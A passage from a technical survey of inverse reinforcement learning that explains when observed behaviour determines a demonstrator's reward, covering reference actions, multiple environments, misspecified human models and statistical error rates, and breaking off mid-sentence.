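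An observer could include the last action in the state, so that the reward can depend on effort. But Home and Away then has four states in two groups with no links between them, and the reward is no longer determined. When the test fails, Cao and colleagues suggest using the $v$ that comes closest to solving the equations, which in a sense makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible.

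### One action whose reward is known

Economists more often assume that they know the reward for one *reference action*, such as doing nothing. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, proved that the choice probabilities then determine the rewards for all other actions, if the observer also knows the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks. The result covers rewards that change over time, and it applies to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning because Kang proves that the model with Gumbel shocks matches it.

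To see why it works, let $a_0$ be the reference action and $k_t(s)$ its known reward. Write the reward formula for $a_0$ and solve for the soft value:

$$v_t(s) = k_t(s) - \lambda\ln\bar\pi_t(a_0\mid s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_0)\,v_{t+1}(s').$$

With $v_T = 0$, the observer knows every term on the right-hand side at the last step. That gives $v_{T-1}$, which gives $v_{T-2}$, and so on back to the start. The reward formula then gives the rewards for the other actions. In Home and Away, suppose the observer knows that staying earns a reward of 1 at Home and 0 Away. The last-step soft values are $1 + 0.693 = 1.693$ and $0.693$, and the first-step value at Home is $1 + 0.313 + 1.693 = 3.006$. These are the soft values of the Home reward, so the reward formula correctly gives 1 for moving away from Home too.

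The recursion gives exactly one reward for any full-support policy and any $k_t$, right or wrong, so the behaviour can never contradict the assumption. Magnac and Thesmar show that the observer needs the reference reward at every step, not just the terminal value.

Observers often set the reference reward to zero everywhere. This is harmless for a single choice, where only differences between actions matter, but in a sequence of choices it is also an assumption about how states compare. Suppose the observer of Home and Away sets the reward for staying to zero in both places. The last-step soft values are now both 0.693, so the two places look equally good. The recursion then puts the whole preference for Home in the first move's rewards, which are −1 for moving away from Home, +1 for moving back, and zero for everything else.

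This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly until the environment changes. If we swap the effects of the two actions, it fails in the same way as the act reward. The observer predicts that the demonstrator will probably leave Home, but the demonstrator is more likely to stay.

More generally, the observer's soft value for each state is too low by the total reward the demonstrator would collect by always taking the reference action from there. If this total is the same in every state, predictions are unaffected. If it varies, the observer will underestimate the appeal of any action that becomes more likely to lead to states where the total is high. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports that in 2014 Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki found important biases of this kind in predictions about the effects of changing the transition probabilities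 or the discount factor.

Some predictions don't depend on the reference reward. If someone pays the demonstrator 0.5 to stay at Home at the first step, the chance of staying rises from 0.731 to 0.818 under every compatible reward, because the payment adds the same amount to the same action. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives a general framework for working out which predictions the data determine even when they don't determine the reward. When several players respond to one another, even the effect of a simple payment may be undetermined. The survey explains that a payment to one player changes how the others behave, which affects the first player much as a change in the dynamics would.

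Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the behaviour the same but changes percentage improvements in total reward. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) compares these to percentage changes in temperature, which depend on whether we measure in Celsius or Kelvin. Under the Home reward, always staying at Home gives a total of 2, against 1.731 for the observed policy, an improvement of 16%. If we add 1 to the reward at every step, the improvement is 7%.

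It is hard to think of a human action whose reward we know in every situation. An economist who studies retirement might set the reward for not working to zero at every age and in every state of health, even though a day off is worth more to someone who is well than to someone in pain. The economist could still predict the effect of a bonus for working, but might be badly wrong about the effect of a treatment that keeps people healthy for longer.

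### The same reward under two conditions

Instead of assuming more about the reward, the observer can collect more data. Suppose the observer sees optimal behaviour for the same reward twice, with different dynamics, different discount factors or both. The reward formula applies to each policy, and both versions must give the same reward. With an infinite horizon, setting them equal gives

$$v^1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}P^1(s'\mid s,a)\,v^1(s') - v^2(s) + \gamma_2\sum_{s'}P^2(s'\mid s,a)\,v^2(s') = \lambda\ln\frac{\pi^2(a\mid s)}{\pi^1(a\mid s)}.$$

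This is a system of $nm$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown soft values. Cao and colleagues prove that it determines the reward up to a constant if the two environments differ enough, but the condition they state is awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into a calculation. Stack the coefficients for all the actions into one matrix,

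$$\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}.$$

(Reversing the signs in the right-hand half doesn't affect the rank.) The observer can determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank $2n-1$. The rank can't be $2n$, because adding a constant to the reward raises both sets of soft values without changing either policy.

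Home and Away shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose the demonstrator gets $h$ for each step that begins at Home and $b$ for choosing "stay" at Home or "move" when Away, which are the actions that lead Home. With an infinite horizon and a temperature of 1, its log-odds of heading Home are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \gamma h.$$

A single policy gives only the sum $\gamma h + b$, where $h$ is the reward for being at Home and $b$ is the reward for taking the action that normally leads there. Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ changes this sum only if $h$ is nonzero. If the effects of the actions are swapped, the log-odds of ending up at Home become $\gamma h - b$. The table compares a demonstrator with $h=1$ and $b=0$ to one with $h=0$ and $b=0.9$.

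| Conditions | Chance of ending the step at Home, $h=1$ | Chance of ending the step at Home, $b=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 0.711 | 0.711 |
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 0.622 | 0.711 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$, effects exchanged | 0.711 | 0.289 |

Rolland and colleagues show that when only the discount factor differs, the rank condition reduces to the uniqueness condition for state-only rewards. Changing the discount factor therefore can't determine how Good compares with Bad in the gambling example, where no choice affects the difference between them.

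As with a time-constant reward, two policies may have no reward in common. Together they have $2n(m-1)$ free parameters, and one reward can account for at most $nm-1$ of them. If no reward fits both policies, either the reward differs between the two sets of conditions or some other part of the model is wrong.

A matrix can have the right rank and still be nearly useless. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the observer finds $h$ by dividing the difference in log-odds by 0.4, so an error of 0.05 in that difference becomes an error of 0.125 in $h$. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the same error becomes 5. The system needs to be *well conditioned*, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer. Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its second smallest. (Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches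 different directions, and the smallest one here is always zero because of the constant.)

Small errors in the estimated dynamics can also give a matrix full rank when the true matrix lacks it. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix passes the test if the estimated matrix's second smallest singular value exceeds $\varepsilon\sqrt{2m}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each transition matrix.

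The method works well in simulations. Cao and colleagues generated a random environment with ten states and five actions. Given one policy, their program found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but were wrong. When they added a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, the program consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random environments with 18 states, all of which had the required rank of 35.

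Real environments often include things nobody controls. If the state includes weather that nobody can influence, a person who loves sunshine behaves exactly like one who doesn't care about it. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward in such environments. They tested this on a model of a firm whose productivity fluctuates on its own. The matrix had rank 552, but determining the reward required rank 799. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, they could determine it exactly.

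This assumption would be hard to satisfy with people. The observer would need to find two people who want the same things but differ in patience, and to know how patient each of them is. Choices alone don't reveal a person's patience, so *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) looks for restrictions on the reward that would let choices reveal it. Many people may not even have a single discount factor. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) examines how far the choices of people who put extra weight on the present determine both that extra weight and their ordinary discounting.

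Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person before and after a change in the environment, which is more realistic. Someone whose usual road closes probably wants the same things the next day. But the observer must assume that the person understands the new conditions and has stopped acting out of habit. The temperature must also stay the same, or the observer must know how it has changed, since a person may choose more erratically in unfamiliar surroundings.

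### How much a prediction requires

An observer who cares about only one new environment may not need to know the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards inferred from two environments give the right policy in a third exactly when watching a demonstrator in the third would not narrow down the reward any further. In one simulation, an agent moves on a grid and is also pushed by the wind. The reward is never fully determined because the agent can't control the wind. Demonstrators from four environments with different winds were still enough to train an optimal policy for any other distribution of wind directions. Similarly, we can predict how the sunshine lover would behave in any weather without knowing that they love sunshine, but not whether they would move to a sunnier city.

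Predicting behaviour in every slightly different environment is much more demanding. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) consider demonstrators who must also keep certain costs below a limit. They ask when all the rewards that fit the demonstrations will produce the same optimal behaviour after any small change in the dynamics and any change in the limits. With the entropy bonus, this happens only when the observer has determined the reward up to a constant. However small the permitted changes in the dynamics, they include two new environments such that any other error in the reward would change the optimal policy in at least one of them. The policy from a single environment is therefore never enough when the reward is unrestricted and there is more than one state.

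They also give a test for restricted rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features and there are no cost limits, the observer can determine it if and only if no nonzero combination of the features is potential shaping. In Home and Away, a reward with only the weight $h$ on being at Home passes. Adding a weight $b$ on heading there makes it fail, because raising $h$ by 1 and lowering $b$ by $\gamma$ is potential shaping.

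Constraints can hide part of the reward even in a single choice. In an adapted example, a commuter whose reward for driving is 2 higher than for taking the bus would drive 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, but a parking permit limits this to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the permit infers that the rewards differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and predicts that the commuter will still drive 75% of the time after the limit is lifted. If the observer knew about the permit, they could infer only that the difference is at least 1.10.

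## What goes wrong when the model of the demonstrator is wrong

An observer has to assume a model of behaviour to infer a reward, and for people that model is always somewhat wrong, because they get tired, pick up skills and overlook options. When their behaviour changes over time, an observer using the maximum-entropy model can explain the change in several ways, each implying something different about what they want.

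### Deadlines, changing wants and fatigue

In the two-step Home and Away example, suppose that where the demonstrator ends up after the last choice also matters. The demonstrator heads Home with probability 0.731 at the first step and 0.622 at the last. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds are 1 and then 0.5. Each of these stories produces exactly that behaviour:

- **Deadline.** Being at Home is worth 1 per step throughout, but the session stops halfway through the period after the last choice, so ending at Home is worth only 0.5.
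- **Changing reward.** There is plenty of time, but the demonstrator is losing interest in Home, which is worth 0.5 by the end.
- **Fatigue.** Home is still worth 1, but the demonstrator is tired and chooses more erratically. The temperature has risen from 1 to 2, which halves the log-odds.

The observer has to change something to distinguish the stories, because no amount of data on these two choices is enough. The table gives the chance of heading Home at the last choice under each story.

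| Story | As observed | With a full step left | After a rest | With a payment of 0.5 for heading Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| Changing reward | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.731 |
| Fatigue | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.731 | 0.679 |

The payment helps because the observer can use it to measure the temperature. If the observer offers it at both steps and it shifts the log-odds half as much at the last step, the temperature has doubled. This assumes that the demonstrator cares equally about the payment at both steps.

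The same problem arises for any full-support policy. The formula for a compatible reward still works with a different positive temperature at each step.

An observer who assumes a constant temperature attributes all changes in the demonstrator's competence to the reward or the deadline. If the observer also assumes a constant reward, only the deadline can explain those changes, and often no constant reward will fit the demonstrations.

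### Demonstrators who are still learning

Learning changes behaviour in a more complicated way than fatigue, because what people do next depends on what has happened to them. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) shows that a demonstrator's learning can help an observer infer their preferences. In the paper's simplest example, one action usually leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If they are switched half the time, both actions are equally likely to produce an apple, so the choices of a demonstrator who knows this reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A demonstrator who is still learning may repeat an action that happened to produce an apple, and so reveal that they like apples.

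A demonstrator who is still learning can reveal which reward is the true one even when a demonstrator with a fixed policy cannot. Giles and Chan built an environment with four possible rewards, all of which give a fixed-policy demonstrator the same behaviour, so watching that demonstrator never helped. Their simulated learner began by valuing every action at zero and updated its estimates from the rewards it received, so its early behaviour depended on the true reward. With fairly low randomness, the observer became almost certain of the right answer within 500 demonstrations.

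All of this requires the observer to know that the demonstrator is learning. On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer who mistook a learner for someone with a fixed policy assigned the true reward a probability barely above the chance level of 4%, even after 181 demonstrations. Mistaking a fixed policy for learning was about as bad. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong mattered much less. For one typical learner, the observer assigned the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the learning rules it could have assumed.

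Inferences from a mistaken learner were worst for the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common habit of letting people practise before recording them. These results came from simulations, though, and the observer had a short list of candidate rewards and learning rules. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several well-known methods for handling human error still assume the policy doesn't change over time.

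### A decision procedure for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without assuming any behavioural model. They define a *planner* as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The observer knows the policy $\pi$ exactly and looks for a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

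Every reward passes this test, because one possible planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Here are four pairs of planner and reward that fit a commuter who always drives to work and gets there on time.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Drives out of habit and wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Likes driving for its own sake |
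| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Hates driving and always does what they hate |
| The true planner in reverse | The true reward with its sign changed | Wants to be late and always picks the worst plan for that |

The second row is a cousin of the myopic reward $\lambda\ln\bar\pi$, which also only restates the behaviour.

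Watching the demonstrator in a second environment can determine the reward if the behavioural model is known. When the model is unknown, this doesn't help distinguish the true planner and reward from their reversed versions, because the two reversals cancel and both pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, written $K(p,R)$. Suppose we have the shortest program for any pair that fits. Adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward gives a program for the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into one of the first three pairs in the table, for example by attaching a zero reward to a planner that always outputs the policy. So for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

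$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p,R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the added lines. The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. The reversed pair is also about as simple as the true one, because reversing both parts takes only a few lines.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic planner has to specify every human bias in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate what people want from the mistakes they make.

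I find the conjecture less convincing than the inequality.

The shortest description of someone's behaviour may well be a description of what they want and how they plan. If so, the true pair of reward and planner is about as short as any other. The added lines then matter, because ten extra bits make an explanation about a thousand times less likely under the usual way of turning program length into probability. But the choice of programming language can easily shift the comparison by ten bits, and the observer can't tell from the behaviour which language to use. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs either.

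### Assumptions about human error, and other data

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and call these normative assumptions. An observer could assume, for example, that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, which would be enough to rule out the commuter who wants to be late.

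Another reply is to look at how the person decides, as well as what they do. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging the odds from his confidence. Here the two rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether it used the cards or Bob's behaviour. We would still need to know that a variable labelled "cards" represented the cards, which is much harder to establish in a brain.

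Some researchers model a specific kind of error in the demonstrator. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains apparently irrational behaviour by imperfect memory and infers the memory limits from what people do. The method assumes that the person and the observer both know the environment dynamics, and the paper describes its memory model as probably too simple for realistic agents. If a model assumes the wrong kind of error, the inferred reward can be wrong too. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fits simulated drivers who have limited attention with a model that assumes unlimited attention and adds an extra reward for driving over ice. In such a fit, a driver who didn't notice the ice can appear to like driving over it.

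Learning the demonstrator's errors from data would avoid having to guess them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried this, but Skalse and Abate report that it ran into significant practical difficulties.

The observer can also be wrong about what the person could do or see. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies observers who assume the wrong set of options. Suppose a commuter takes each of two buses half the time and doesn't know that there is a tram. An observer who gives the tram a 1% probability of being chosen will infer that it is worse than either bus by about $\ln 50 \approx 3.9$ times the temperature, even though the commuter might love it. Similarly, if a kitchen has run out of everything but two bad dishes and a diner orders the better one, an observer who doesn't know about the shortage will infer that the diner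 likes bad food.

Leaving out an option that the person did consider can be harmless. In a single softmax choice, the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on the other options, so the observer can ignore the days the commuter took the tram and still compare the buses correctly. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* also finds conditions under which a wrong set of options does no harm on average, while other mistakes about the options do serious damage.

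Missing records can also make a sensible treatment look like a mistake, because the doctor may have seen something at the bedside that nobody wrote down. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. A small change suggests that missing information is a plausible explanation, but it can't show that the doctor had that information.

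### How wrong can a slightly wrong model be?

If some assumption about the demonstrator is unavoidable, we need to know how accurate it has to be. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, look for a guarantee on how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model is only slightly wrong.

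The distance compares how two rewards rank policies. To compute it, each reward is replaced by the one with the lowest sum of squares among all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by shifting reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Each replacement is then rescaled to length 1, and the distance is half the length of the straight line between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two rescaled rewards, the distance is $\sin(\theta/2)$, so rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to 60 degrees.

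Assuming the wrong temperature does no harm by this measure if it is wrong by the same factor throughout. If the true temperature is 1 and the observer assumes 2, every difference in the inferred reward doubles, which doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. In the fatigue example, an observer who assumes a constant temperature halves the value of ending at Home but not the value of being there earlier, which can change the ranking.

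The results for the discount factor and the environment dynamics are much worse. However small the error in either, Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee better than a distance of 0.5 is possible when every reward is allowed. (For the discount factor, this excludes environments where actions have no effect on the next state.)

Their explanation for the discount factor uses an environment with three states, to which we add numbers here. A demonstrator can go straight to the end, for a reward of 0, or take a detour that brings a reward of $u$ now and $w$ one step later. At a temperature of 1, the log-odds of taking the detour are $u + \gamma w$. Suppose the true reward is $u=1$ and $w=0$, so the demonstrator takes the detour with probability 0.731. The true discount factor is 0.90, but the observer believes it is 0.91. Under that belief, every reward with $u + 0.91w = 1$ fits the behaviour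 perfectly.

| Inferred reward now, $u$ | Inferred reward later, $w$ | Value of the detour at 0.91 | Value of the detour at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −8.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| −90 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| −181 | 200 | 1 | −1 |

Under the last reward function and the true discount factor, the detour is a bad choice, although the demonstrator prefers it. This reward function's distance from the true one is 1. A smaller error in the discount factor can have the same effect with larger numbers, such as a believed discount factor of 0.901 and a later reward of 2,000.

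Being wrong about the dynamics can cause a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where the ground is slippery, so that a step to the right goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, and another might give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 on slippery ground, so an observer who believes the ground is slippery can't tell them apart. But if the ground is actually firm, a step to the right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

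### What the worst cases have in common

The bad rewards in the detour example must include very large numbers that almost cancel. If we know that no single reward exceeds 10 in size, confusing 0.90 with 0.91 changes the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which is too little to reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid their negative results, but note that the restricted set has to contain the true reward. Under their definition, a single bad pair of rewards is also enough to break the guarantee, however unlikely that pair is. If the observer chooses only from a set that probably contains the true reward, a guarantee within that set holds with the same probability that the set contains the true reward.

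The harm in the detour example also comes from changing the discount factor between inferring the reward and using it. At a discount factor of 0.91, all four inferred rewards favour the detour, as the demonstrator does. More generally, an observer who infers and plans with the same discount factor in the original environment ranks policies by their expected discounted total of $\ln\bar\pi$. The demonstrator's ranking has the same form but uses the true discount factor. A small error in the discount factor therefore changes the weights on later steps, and hence the differences between policies, only slightly. The same argument covers small errors in the dynamics. Skalse and Abate's theorems compare both rewards under one discount factor and one set of dynamics, so they apply when someone uses the inferred reward under other assumptions, which is a common reason for inferring a reward.

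Their third negative result concerns small changes in the policy itself, such as errors in estimating it from data. For any model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward, including maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank policies in almost opposite orders. At a temperature of 1, a commuter whose reward is 0.01 higher for the first of two routes takes it 50.25% of the time, and one whose reward is 0.01 lower for it takes it 49.75% of the time. The distance between their rewards is 1, because the distance does not depend on the size of rewards, but either commuter would lose only 0.01 in reward by taking the wrong route.

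Skalse and Abate acknowledge that near-zero rewards are not very worrying by themselves, but add that requiring rewards to have a certain size doesn't help, because potential shaping can supply the size without affecting behaviour. Requiring a minimum size after removing the shaping does help. What remains depends only on the logarithms of the action probabilities, so if it isn't too small and no action is too rare, a small change in the policy can change the ranking only a little. For the commuter, if one route is better by at least 1, its probability is at least 0.731, and an error of half a percentage point can't make it look like the worse route.

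### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. They describe the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$ and let the observer choose the values $\tilde\theta$ that make the demonstrations most likely under the assumed model. If $\theta^*$ are the true values, then

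$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D\big(\pi_{\text{true}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The right-hand side measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices when it is given the true reward. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, to curve downwards by at least $c$ everywhere.

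With unlimited data, the curvature implies that the true parameters fit worse than the best-fitting ones by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. No parameters can fit better than the person's actual policy, and the true parameters fit worse than that policy by $D$. The first gap is therefore at most $D$, so the squared error is at most $2D/c$.

For a single choice between two routes with a temperature of 1, let $\theta$ be the difference in reward and $p$ the model's probability of choosing the first route. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.09 when $|\theta| \le 2.2$. If the true difference is 2.2, the model predicts a 90–10 split, but a careless person might split 85–15. The divergence is then 0.012, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.52. The observer infers a difference of 1.73, an error of 0.46.

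The bound gives no guarantee in the detour example. The probabilities depend only on $u+\gamma w$, so we can raise $u$ and lower $w$ without changing them, and the likelihood has no curvature in that direction. The same is true whenever the parameters allow potential shaping. Hong and colleagues' condition therefore excludes the large cancelling rewards behind Skalse and Abate's results on the discount factor, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Skalse and Abate object that few real problems have a unique best-fitting reward, and that a small difference in parameters can still reverse the ranking of policies.

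Hong and colleagues also prove a bound on the divergence that shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor or the dynamics. But the bound is loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 in size, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it is 4.4, which is larger than the divergence could ever be for a forecast that gives each action equal probability.

The same paper also gives a negative result for the case without the curvature condition. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, it is possible to construct, for any set of demonstrations, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and is most likely to take the demonstrated actions, but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's probabilities at exactly the actions in the data, which is hard to imagine happening by accident.

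Their experiments support the optimistic result where it applies. They recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The observer had to infer the pad's position, and its error fell steadily as its model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play. But the position was a single unknown number, so inferring it was much easier than inferring a whole reward.

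### Bounding mistakes instead of modelling them

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people make mistakes. They assume only that the observer knows an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward each demonstrator $k$ loses compared with the best policy. The observer keeps every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_\pi G_r(\pi) - G_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator } k,$$

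where $G_r$ is the expected discounted total, rescaled so that the discount weights sum to 1. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards.

Suppose a commuter takes the first of two routes 90% of the time, and let $d$ be how much better that route is than the second. Compared with always taking the better route, the commuter's average loss per trip is $0.1d$ if $d$ is positive and $0.9|d|$ if it is negative. If the observer knows that this average loss is at most 0.1, $d$ must lie between −0.11 and 1. The maximum-entropy model at a temperature of 1 would instead give a single value for $d$, 2.2, which implies an average loss of 0.22.

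With the new method, none of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal, provided that together they cover enough of the environment. Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the best policy under the true reward fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 with the new method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum-entropy method, because the latter assigns high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. The new method also did better when the demonstrations were imperfect examples of arithmetic for a small language model.

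As with a perfect optimiser, a constant reward always fits. To choose a more useful one, Kim and colleagues pick the remaining reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad. This choice adds another assumption about what the demonstrators want.

The limits $\epsilon_k$ are assumptions of the same kind, because how much reward someone loses depends on the reward the observer is trying to infer. If the commuter's true $d$ is 2.2, a limit of 0.1 excludes it, and the observer can't detect the error from the behaviour because many other values still fit. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking how well the result performs. The observer can measure that performance for a robot on a grid, but would need some other way to tell whether an inferred reward matched what a person wants.

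## Finite demonstrations and simulated demonstrators

An observer with a finite set of demonstrations has to estimate the policy before inferring a reward from it. The reward formula uses the logarithm of each action's probability, and a logarithm changes fastest near zero, so the observer learns least about the actions the demonstrator rarely takes. Statistical theory gives rates at which the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. Simulations can measure the error directly, because the experimenter chose the demonstrator's reward and can compare it with the inferred one.

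### Rare actions

Suppose a demonstrator visits a state $n$ times and takes some action with probability $p$ on each visit. The observed frequency typically misses $p$ by about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the typical error in its logarithm,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,n}}.$$

With 100 visits to a state, the standard error of the logarithm of an action's observed frequency is about 0.1 if the action has probability 50% and about 1 if it has probability 1%. Reducing the error for the 1% action to 0.1 takes 9,900 visits. The 1% action also has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 visits, in which case the logarithm of its observed frequency is minus infinity.

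These errors can accumulate. An observer who fixes the soft values with a reference action adds up that action's estimated log-probabilities over all later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a long horizon, a consistent error of 0.1 in each log-probability produces an error of 1 in the soft value.

Most statistical results average the error over the actions the demonstrator takes, so errors on rare actions add little. If the estimated reward for an action taken 1% of the time is off by 3, this adds only 0.09 to the average squared error. But if a road closes and the rare action becomes the best one left, the observer's prediction depends on that estimate.

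### Error rates, and which reward they apply to

More data from the same environment can't distinguish between compatible rewards, so each statistical result needs a rule for picking one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) uses the unique compatible reward whose square has the smallest average, weighting each state and action by how often it occurs in the demonstrations.

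The observer sees one long record of $N$ steps and knows the temperature and the discount factor. The analysis assumes that the demonstrator's state soon stops depending on where it started, and that every policy the observer considers gives each action at least some fixed positive probability. If the true policy belongs to a class with a limited number of parameters, the average squared error in the reward shrinks like $\tau/N$, apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\tau$ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. A record of 10,000 steps with a mixing time of 100 therefore gives about as much information as 100 independent observations.

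The rate is slower when the observer assumes only that the soft values of the actions vary smoothly with the state. With $d$ continuous state variables and smoothness $\beta$, the squared error shrinks like $N^{-2\beta/(d+2\beta)}$. For $\beta = 1$, halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data with two variables and 64 times as much with ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no method can achieve a substantially better rate in general.

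Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour get a faster rate in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by assuming more about the reward. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, the horizon is finite, and no combination of the features may leave behaviour unchanged. With $n$ independent demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks like $1/n$, whereas earlier bounds for this kind of method shrank like $1/\sqrt n$. A lower bound shows that $1/n$ is the best rate when outcomes are certain and the model is correct.

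In the theorem, each error is measured by its effect on behaviour, so the estimate of a weight that has little effect can still be far off. Suppose that, in the two-step Home and Away example, the only unknown is the reward $h$ for each step that begins at Home. With 500 demonstrations that start at Home, the typical error in $h$ is 0.10 if $h$ is 1. If $h$ is 5, the typical error is about 0.55, because the demonstrator then leaves Home less than 1% of the time.

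If no weights reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, the same $1/n$ rate applies to the weights that come closest. More data then reduces the sampling error but not the misfit. When outcomes are random, feature matching and maximum likelihood agree with unlimited data but can give different answers with finite data. Feature matching is still a convex problem, so a computer can reliably find its best solution, but maximum likelihood generally isn't convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any practical method has the best possible accuracy in this case.

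Economists' approach of fixing the reward for a reference action has a statistical theory too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises it by assuming that the observer knows an average reward in each state, $\sum_a \mu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$, for some chosen weights $\mu$. Putting all the weight on one action gives the usual assumption. At a temperature of 1, the method first trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's actions, which gives an estimate of $\ln\bar\pi$. It then uses repeated regressions to solve

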